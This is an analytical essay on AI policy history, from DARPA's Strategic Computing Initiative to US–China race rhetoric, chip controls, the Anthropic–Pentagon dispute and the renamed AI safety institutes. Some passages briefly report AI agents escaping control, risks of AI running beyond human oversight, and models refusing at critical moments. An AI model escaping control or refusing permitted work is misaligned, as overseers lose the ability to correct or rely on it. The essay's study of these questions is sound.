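Roland and Shiman also blame the management. Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left DARPA within months of one another in 1985, and their successors kept changing the plan for combining the programme's parts. Budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987. President Reagan protected the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield, so programmes such as Strategic Computing bore more of the cuts. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, preferred to fund technologies that were already advancing and withdrew support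 from expert systems, on which all three applications relied. His colleague Stephen Squires concentrated on parallel computers, aiming for a trillion operations a second.

By the early 1990s DARPA had replaced the goal of machine intelligence with high-performance computing, mainly for scientific calculations. It never formally announced that the original plan had failed. The results were mixed:

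| Part of the programme | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Cancelled, though Carnegie Mellon University continued to develop research vehicles |
| Pilot's associate | Cancelled after producing some useful components |
| Battle management | Gave the navy two working systems for planning and analysis |
| Speech and natural language | Met or exceeded the 1983 goals |
| Vision and general-purpose expert systems | Fell far short of the goals |
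| Parallel computers | Worked, but were hard to program and suited only some problems |

DART, a logistics program added later, helped the American military plan transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution justified everything the initiative had spent on AI, but they give no calculation to support it.

Framing AI as a strategic asset helped to raise money and choose the first projects, but had much less influence on which ones succeeded. DARPA had called for advances in both planning software and computer vision, but only planning software improved.

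### Objections from computer scientists

The best-known critics were Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of an electronic discussion at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in 1981. They argued that the applications would turn the whole programme towards "killer robots", so that someone designing chips or studying reasoning would be contributing to weapons, whatever their intentions. The group also asked who would program a robot's rules for opening fire, and how it would recognise friendly soldiers or children.

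DARPA described the land vehicle as a scout, but critics rightly suspected that the agency had more than reconnaissance in mind. Its plan suggested that the military might also send "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on attack missions. DARPA also expected missile defence to rely almost completely on automated systems because there would be so little time to react.

Two prominent members, Severo Ornstein and the AI researcher Terry Winograd, argued that computers were too unreliable for such decisions. Ornstein said AI had been "full of false promises and hype". The claim that AI will not work is compatible with the claim that it will produce dangerous weapons, because an unreliable weapon is especially dangerous if commanders trust it.

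Many of the critics also thought that Strategic Computing was secretly part of Reagan's missile shield, but Roland and Shiman found no evidence for this. Cooper privately doubted that the shield could work and helped to move its research out of DARPA. The programme never produced the autonomous weapons its critics feared, largely because AI at the time was as limited as they had said. Most researchers accepted the programme, which brought new money without taking any from existing projects. The group's opposition even improved its reputation in the Pentagon.

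Some of the military's own advisers also dissented. Robert Everett, who had worked on American air-defence computers, thought the armed forces needed to understand their problems better before they bought more computing power. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. He recommended powerful microcomputers, which were already improving because of commercial demand. DARPA's plan largely ignored this practical alternative. Companies competing to sell personal computers eventually spent far more on research and development than DARPA's $1 billion.

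### Soviet "tools to think with"

The Institute for Law & AI contrasts Strategic Computing with Soviet research, where the official view of computers as mere "tools to think with" had led scientists to shift from humanlike machines to managing complex systems.

This doctrine did not hold back early Soviet computer development, which the state and the military valued highly. Both superpowers therefore treated computing as a strategic asset, so that framing alone cannot explain why only one made thinking machines a goal. The metaphor may have made the difference, but the comparison is loose because the Soviet campaign against cybernetics took place three decades before Strategic Computing, and the two countries also differed in their industries, universities and political systems.

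The American programme's most useful military products were closer to the Soviet idea than to the programme's own ambitions. The navy's planning systems and DART helped officers manage ships, troops and supplies. Neither resembled the pilot's associate, which its planners imagined as something like the robot R2-D2 from *Star Wars*.

### Grant calls from 2007 to 2023

Military funding for AI research continued after 1993, and its calls for proposals show how officials describe the work they want. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) downloaded 46,175 calls for proposals from the US government's grants website. They kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department, then discarded everything but the PDFs, which left 7,187 documents.

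These documents cover every subject the department funds, and the researchers did not read them all closely. They chose which ones to interpret using keyword searches, a program that grouped calls with almost identical titles, and a statistical model that sorted passages by topic. The selection included three long-running series of calls for basic research and some of the 101 DARPA calls that a search for "AI" returned. The study can show that a way of describing research recurs, but not how common it is.

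Basic research is supposed to seek knowledge without a particular application in mind. Scientists who don't want to work on weapons often rely on the distinction between basic and applied research. But Widder and colleagues found that funding calls for basic research repeatedly mention military uses. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship is for "blue sky" research with no specific product in view, though it must relate to long-term national security needs. An army programme for historically Black colleges and universities invites basic research on lidar, which measures distances with lasers, and suggests that it could help aim artillery.

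In 2022, basic and applied research together received less than 10% of the Defense Department's research and development budget. Applied research received about three times as much as basic research, which therefore got less than 2.5%. These are small sums for the military, but universities can depend heavily on them. Carnegie Mellon received 42% of its research funding from the department, according to figures it published in 2023. Its computer science school classed Crusher, an autonomous military vehicle, as "non-weapons" research because the university had not put any weapons on it.

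Widder and colleagues also describe a recurring argument for further funding, which they call "one small problem". Officials praise a technique, point out that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and ask for research to close the gap. In a 2011 call, for example, officials wrote that game theory describes "emotionless geniuses" better than ordinary people. In a 2021 call, they praised reinforcement learning for its success at chess and Go but questioned whether it would work on practical problems.

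This pattern is weaker evidence of militarism than the researchers suggest. Almost anyone calling for research has to say what is promising and what is still unknown. A medical funder, for example, might say that a drug works well in young patients and ask for trials in older ones. The researchers did not examine civilian calls, so they can't show that the military uses the argument more often than civilian funders do. Military influence is clearer in the problems officials choose and the conditions they count as realistic.

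In 2016 the Vannevar Bush fellowship's neuroscience topic included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from brain injuries. In later calls, the interfaces were meant to connect soldiers to AI systems, and studies of the brain were meant to inspire new kinds of AI. The description no longer included recovery from injury, although researchers could presumably still have worked on it.

Official attitudes to AI also changed. In some funding calls from 2017 and 2018, officials criticised the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and several calls forbade applicants to use it. By about 2020 officials were describing the spread of AI as inevitable, though they still listed many of the same weaknesses. One call that year, from a social science programme, left open whether AI brings power but said that "the world finds itself in a race to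 develop and deploy these technologies".

Researchers influence the military too. Widder and colleagues found that new techniques appeared in military funding calls soon after they became popular in universities. They describe the relationship as "mutual enlistment", in which officials adopt researchers' methods and then ask for military uses of them, while researchers learn to present their interests as answers to military problems. All three authors are critical of this relationship, though Gururaja acknowledges that military funding supports some of his own work.

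Grant calls show what officials hope to fund, but a researcher may promise a battlefield use in a proposal and then spend the grant on something much more general. DARPA's history suggests that this happens. In the 1970s and early 1980s, its computing office sometimes rewrote universities' budget proposals in terms that Congress wanted to hear. Comparing the calls with the grants the department awarded and the papers that followed would show how far the calls change research.

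### Civilian uses of military research

Defenders of military funding can point to many civilian benefits. DARPA paid for ARPANET and for early work on computer graphics and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. Strategic Computing supported MOSIS, a service that let university researchers submit a chip design electronically and receive the finished chip. In the course that inspired the service, students had chips of their own design within weeks. MOSIS trained a generation of designers who could not otherwise have afforded to make a chip. DARPA also supported speech research through its common task method, and this research led to commercial products.

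Roland and Shiman conclude that the initiative probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme, and more effectively than most. The case for civilian benefits is strongest for the parts least related to the three applications. A chip service is useful to almost anyone who designs electronics, whereas the pilot's associate had few uses outside a cockpit. However, Kahn needed the applications to win funding for the rest.

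These benefits do not prove that the military was the best source of funding, because other priorities might have produced more. *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen's review of Roland and Shiman's history, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI. Bowen wonders what might have happened if the initiative had supported networking instead. Kahn had included networks in his plan, but a colleague kept networking research out of the programme until the late 1980s. By then the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, had taken the lead. It built on technology that DARPA had paid for, but it did not need a military application to justify the work.

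## The US–China race in American AI policy

In the 1980s, DARPA's director warned Congress about Japan to win money for AI research, and the agency's plans then focused on the Soviet Union. Since the late 2010s, American officials have made the same kind of argument about China, but they have used it to justify restricting chip exports, opposing regulation and speeding up military use of commercial AI, as well as funding research.

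### Competition in American news

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, measured how often the American press described AI as a competition. The researchers searched 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources, published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They looked for four frames in those articles. They detected the "AI Competition" frame by searching for terms such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" or "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

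| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, but it appeared in only about 1.4% of the articles on AI. More than 95% used none of the frames, and many of those were ordinary financial reports. The competition frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015, before the main policies were adopted. China published its national AI plan in 2017, and Congress set up a commission on AI and national security in 2018.

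Imbrie and colleagues counted rivalry between companies as well as between states, so not all of this language was about China. The largest source, with 380 occurrences, was PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounts for 30% of the total, and a press release is more likely to promote a product than to warn about China.

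Imbrie and colleagues suggest that tougher language in foreign-policy publications between 2012 and 2015 may have encouraged general outlets to write about competition, though their counts can't be used to test this. News coverage seldom used the frame, so any influence it had on policy probably came through the much smaller group of people who write official reports.

### From a national commission to chip controls

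Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to compete with China. They wanted Congress to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to keep American chip-making at least two generations ahead of China's. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that rivals would obey it. Schmidt invested in AI companies while he chaired the commission, so his financial interests aligned with its advice.

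In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The speech explained a decision officials had largely made already, since in August they had told the chip maker Nvidia to stop selling its best chips to China without a licence.

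The 2022 rule covered chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number processed. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so it was legal. This is another case of Goodhart's law, in which a company adjusted a product to a regulator's measure. Officials removed the condition on data exchange in 2023.

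The government tightened the controls several times up to January 2025, then partly relaxed them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that since January 2026 officials have considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, rather than with a presumption of refusal. Sellers must certify, among other things, that the exports will not materially delay American orders. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit.

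The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* links the controls to a belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) wins the whole contest. That belief may explain why the Biden administration's rules were strict, but not why the Trump administration, which talks about the race at least as much, relaxed them.

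### The Manhattan Project as a model

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence first. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the military's highest priority for supplies. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, also advised the head of Palantir, a company that sells AI software to the armed forces.

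The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret during the Second World War. The government controlled nearly all the work and could tell for certain whether the bomb worked. AGI has no agreed test, and private companies were already spending enormous sums on it in 2024, so it is less obvious what a government project would add. The commission's comparison also leaves out a warning from this history. Fear of a German bomb started the project, but by the end of 1944 investigators in Europe had evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else kept working on it.

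Schmidt came to oppose a Manhattan Project for AI. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that if the United States tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, China would attack the project before it succeeded.

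### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed turning this danger into a source of stability. They called the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the cold-war condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally bomb them. To make accidental war less likely, the three recommended that governments agree on which acts would lead to which responses and build large data centres away from cities.

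The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) then urged the government to base its AI policy on the paper's three pillars: deterrence, competitiveness and nonproliferation. Nonproliferation would include export controls and chips that can verify their own location.

Nuclear deterrence and deterrence by sabotage both work without trust, because each side relies on its own ability to hurt the other. A nuclear power can retaliate even after a surprise attack, so its threat remains credible, but sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. If, for example, a government has a 70% chance of noticing the project in time and a 60% chance of stopping it once noticed, the project still has a 58% chance of success. A leader who believes that superintelligence will determine which country dominates the century might well accept those odds.

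It is also harder to identify a bid for superintelligence than a nuclear attack. Suppose a country runs 20 very large training projects, only one of which is such a bid. If its rival's intelligence service flags 90% of real bids and 10% of harmless projects, it will raise, on average, 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. About two in three alarms would be false, and bombing a data centre in response to a false alarm could start a war.

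Attacks on nuclear weapons programmes are a closer comparison. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by starting a larger, secret programme. Sabotaging an AI project might likewise only delay it, especially if the developers keep copies of the model elsewhere. Unlike Iraq, China and the United States could also retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The threat might even hasten the conflict it is supposed to prevent. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to AGI. A lead that reassures Washington could make China think it has little time left to act.

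Fortune (2026) reports that some experts instead favour an agreement like those on nuclear arms control, with verifiable limits on both sides. Inspectors could count large data centres more easily than improvements in software, so such an agreement might need frequent revision. People use the nuclear comparison to argue for building AI first, for threatening to destroy it and for agreeing to limit it. The comparison conveys how high the stakes are, but people still need other reasons to choose among these policies.

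### The Action Plan and the 2026 military strategy

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Its first sentence states that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan contains more than 90 measures, including removing regulations, approving data centres faster, selling American AI systems to allies and enforcing chip controls more strictly.

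Some of these priorities did not depend on the race. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office, six months before the plan, and companies that build data centres want quick permits whatever China does. The race framing also did not exclude safety altogether, since the plan recommends research into how AI models work and how to control them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, supported export controls in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, but also wanted a national transparency requirement for AI developers and opposed proposals to stop states from passing their own AI laws.

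The military version followed in January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, with seven "pace-setting projects":

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Develop and test new ways of fighting with AI, using combat units and technology companies |
| Agent Network | Use AI agents to plan and manage battles, including strikes |
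| Ender's Foundry | Improve military simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Turn intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons much faster |
| Project Grant | Use AI to make deterrence more responsive |
| GenAI.mil | Give about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | Automate administrative work |

Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that his department had to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". He thus treated imperfect alignment, a problem that safety researchers want to solve before deployment, as an acceptable risk of moving fast.

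Under the Strategic Computing Initiative, the military paid for the research and could choose the applications. By 2026 it was one of many customers for models that companies had built with private money, and those companies set their own terms of use. Hegseth therefore ordered that future AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

### Anthropic's limits on military use

Claude was already part of military operations. The Department of War began using it in 2024, according to the April 2026 court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. On 27 February 2026, after months of negotiation, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth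 banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work, and designated it a "supply chain risk". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, this label lets the government exclude companies that might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage.

The department argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also argued that it can't control its models once the military has deployed them in classified settings, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

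That last argument answers the fear that Anthropic might switch off a model during a war, but it is a weaker answer to the worry that a model trained to refuse certain requests could refuse at a critical moment. The department could deal with both worries by buying from another company. They are reasons to end a contract, but forbidding a contractor to use Claude in its civilian business needs further justification. Anthropic also pointed out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while calling it a security risk.

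As Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief, Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, so two courts heard the dispute, and they reached opposite conclusions. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She called the government's evidence "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and considered the designation unlawful retaliation.

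On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during important operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the department's action "a spectacular overreach".

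On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

The strategic-asset framing influenced how the Washington judges balanced the two sides' interests. When they refused in April to suspend the designation, they weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains "vital AI technology" during a war. This comparison gives little weight to Americans whom the government might put under surveillance, although one of the two limits at issue was meant to protect them.

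Yet Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published while the case was in court, also calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. People who share the race framing can therefore still disagree about who should control AI. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls, which means the government was protecting the technology of a supplier it had labelled a risk that same year.

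### Company lobbying and public opinion

AI companies use the race to argue for quite different policies:

| Company | Request | How the race supports it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in 2025 | Permission to train models on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the same data anyway |
| Nvidia | Permission to sell more chips to China | Chinese developers will keep relying on American technology |
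| Anthropic | Stricter chip controls | Chinese developers will have less computing power |

Nvidia and Anthropic each ask for export policies that suit their business. Nvidia sells chips, while Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese models. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) argued that China's leaders know where they are behind and are mobilising vast resources to catch up. That may be correct, but a government should not rely on companies to judge how much it matters for export policy.

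Most Americans support both US leadership in AI and regulation of it. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded, about four in five Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment found a similar willingness to support both military investment and cooperation with China. Politicians who claim that the public wants to win the race are probably right, but they can't infer from this that it wants to remove the rules.

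### Arguments against the race framing

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, made an influential early case against framing AI development as a race. It separated the danger of talking about a race from the dangers of running one and of one side winning. Even if nobody is racing, the talk can make governments feel threatened and discourage them from consulting the public. A real race adds pressure to neglect safety and could lead to armed conflict. If one side wins, it may hold far too much power.

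A simple calculation shows why people who accept this logic can still disagree about what to do. Suppose the United States and China can each develop AI carefully or fast. A country that goes fast alone gains a lead worth 10 points, and the other loses 10. Going fast also creates a risk of a disaster in which both countries would lose 100 points. The table gives the expected result for the United States if each country that goes fast adds either 5 or 15 percentage points to that risk.

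| Choices | 5 points of risk each | 15 points of risk each |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0 | 0 |
| US fast, China careful | +5 | −5 |
| US careful, China fast | −15 | −25 |
| Both fast | −10 | −30 |

With the smaller risk, each country does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and end up worse off than if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the two countries need an enforceable agreement to escape it. With the larger risk, each country does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so neither has a reason to race. The threshold between the two cases is 10 percentage points. The race framing emphasises the lead more than the shared risk, so people who rely on it may assume without checking that the smaller risk applies.

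Many people who work at AI companies think their companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees signed a petition in July 2026 asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. They said competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone.

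The political scientist Jeffrey Ding raises a different objection in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that countries benefit most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their economies, which they can do without inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemical science, but the United States gained more from new machinery because it trained many engineers to use it.

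For example, suppose AI raises output by 20% in the firms that use it, and those firms make up 10% of a country's economy. Total output rises by 2%. In a second country, worse AI raises output by only 15%, but the firms that use it make up 40% of the economy, so total output rises by 6%. Ding would therefore spend more on technical education and adoption, which get less attention when officials compare only the best models. His argument is strong for economic growth but weaker for cyberattacks, where a single user with the best model could do great damage.

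*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, disputes seven assumptions behind Anthropic's position, including that the next two years will decide the contest. Ding notes that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026–27, and that the company now writes about 2028. This is a fair warning that such deadlines move. But the original period has another year to run, and AI advanced very quickly in 2026, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

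In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Kerry McInerney, who studies AI and race, argues that American writing about a Chinese AI threat revives stereotypes of Chinese people as a single, machine-like mass in conflict with Western civilisation. Her close reading can't measure how common such language is, and criticism of the Chinese government is not racist in itself. Still, suspicion of Chinese researchers has had practical effects. Under the China Initiative (2018–2022), the Justice Department investigated many academics of Chinese descent, and several prosecutions collapsed. Driving away Chinese researchers would weaken the US effort to lead in AI, because they make up a large share of the country's best people in the field.

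### The case for taking the race seriously

The race has real military stakes. China's armed forces have made "intelligentised" warfare part of their official doctrine, and AI can already guide a drone to its target after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. A hostile government with such a model could break into many systems before their owners repaired them. In Senate testimony that June, Feith (2026) cited Mythos as evidence of the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, and argued that America had to win the race with China.

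Amodei accepts these stakes but wants to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), published in September, proposes outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, then limits on the pace of development in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei had become worried by AI's growing role in building its successors and by the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he warns that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and let projects associated with the Communist Party dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

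Amodei therefore argues that democracies can slow AI development only by the length of their lead. If American companies are eight months ahead, they can spend up to eight months on extra safety work. If export controls on chips hold Chinese developers back by another four months, the American companies can spend up to twelve. But if a spy copies the leading model, most of the lead disappears at once, so the policy also depends on keeping models secure.

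The calculation treats the lead as one number, but Bauschard points out that the United States could have the best model while China had more robots, factories and trained engineers, and that drones need all of these. He also sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China could control its own AI as a weapon. Amodei partly answers this, since he expects Chinese projects to risk losing control too. His claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" that risk is harder to accept, because his essay describes dangerous incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

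*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. Karpf would rather have the government enforce rules than let companies design their own supervision. His objection is a good reason to change who hires and pays the evaluators, but it does not refute the argument that a slower pace would make AI safer.

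*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) still rejects a complete pause and calls for Washington to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The two aims can conflict, because China is less likely to accept limits on AI from a country that is trying to restrict its access to chips.

### What the Chinese government says it wants

Chinese leaders aim to lead the world in AI while also calling for international cooperation. In their 2017 AI plan, they called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2023 they launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed technological barriers, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. These appeals also serve China's interests, because it would benefit from a group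 that limits export controls.

American readers can find support for either view of China in Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. Chhabra cites them as evidence of a drive to surpass the United States. Xi did call for self-reliance in AI, but he also spoke of unprecedented risks and said that AI should be an international public good.

Chinese domestic policy is closer to Ding's account than to a sprint for AGI. The "AI Plus" programme, announced in August 2025, aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Some Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI, but an American official who measures the contest only by the best model will miss adoption, the goal for which China's government has set numerical targets.

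### Talks in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, and the Nvidia chips that Washington had licensed for China were still not arriving in September (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

At their September summit in Washington, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Before the summit, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* had urged them to discuss the pace of AI development as well.

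The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Safety researchers have long used that term for machines that people might not be able to control, but it can equally describe a prize worth winning. The same summit produced both the new name and the incident channel, so nobody can tell whether the name had any effect of its own.

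Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that they did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls.

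The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than the agreement between Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching the system on.

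The two governments reached these agreements while still seeing each other as rivals. Each had a reason to talk because it thought the other's AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline for similar reasons in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, and both continued to build missiles afterwards.

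## The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced AI for dangers. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Staff at both test leading companies' models, often before release, for dangers such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

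Each institute was renamed on an exact date, so its work before and after is easy to compare. But both countries had recently changed government, Britain in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025. A new government can change an institute's priorities without renaming it, so a difference between the two periods may not be due to the name.

### Britain's remit in 2023 and 2025

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". He wanted the institute to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus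 on bias in AI*.

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The table compares the two remits.

| Subject | 2023 remit | February 2025 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Included | Main focus |
| Crime | Included | New criminal-misuse team, working with the Home Office |
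| AI acting beyond human control | Included | Still included |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Left to other parts of Kyle's department |
| Misinformation | Included | Not mentioned, but "freedom of speech" excluded |

Ten days later, in the statement to Parliament *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said its focus had been on security from the start. Good evidence supports this. In September 2023 the taskforce that became the institute already had the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, on its advisory board. The institute's first detailed test results, in May 2024, covered five language models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, their hacking skills, their ability to act alone and how easily users could get round their safeguards, with no tests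 for bias.

But the institute's remit had always gone beyond security. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, points out that Sunak had also asked it to study how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services. The institute had invited grant applications on these subjects. Kyle was right about where most of the effort had gone, but his announcement narrowed what the institute was supposed to study.

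Meyer suggests that Britain was aligning itself with President Trump, and the timing fits. In the same week, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. On the day Kyle spoke in Munich, Vice President JD Vance told the same conference that European governments were suppressing free speech. The institute had no power over speech, so the promise not to interfere with it was probably aimed at Washington.

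Kyle (2025) gave a different reason in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, writing that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. This increase is a good reason to do more work on weapons and hacking, but it does not explain why he ruled out work on bias.

### British research after the renaming

The institute was still concerned about AI running out of control, although Meyer had inferred from the announcement that it no longer seemed to be. Kyle told Parliament that the government could not ignore the possibility of risks from "the models themselves", as well as from people who misuse them. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, with money from OpenAI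 and others.

In 2024, under its old name, the institute had announced £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI's risks. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because companies and charities provided part of the newer fund. Still, alignment, the main research problem under the optimiser framing, gained funding after the institute took a name associated with national security.

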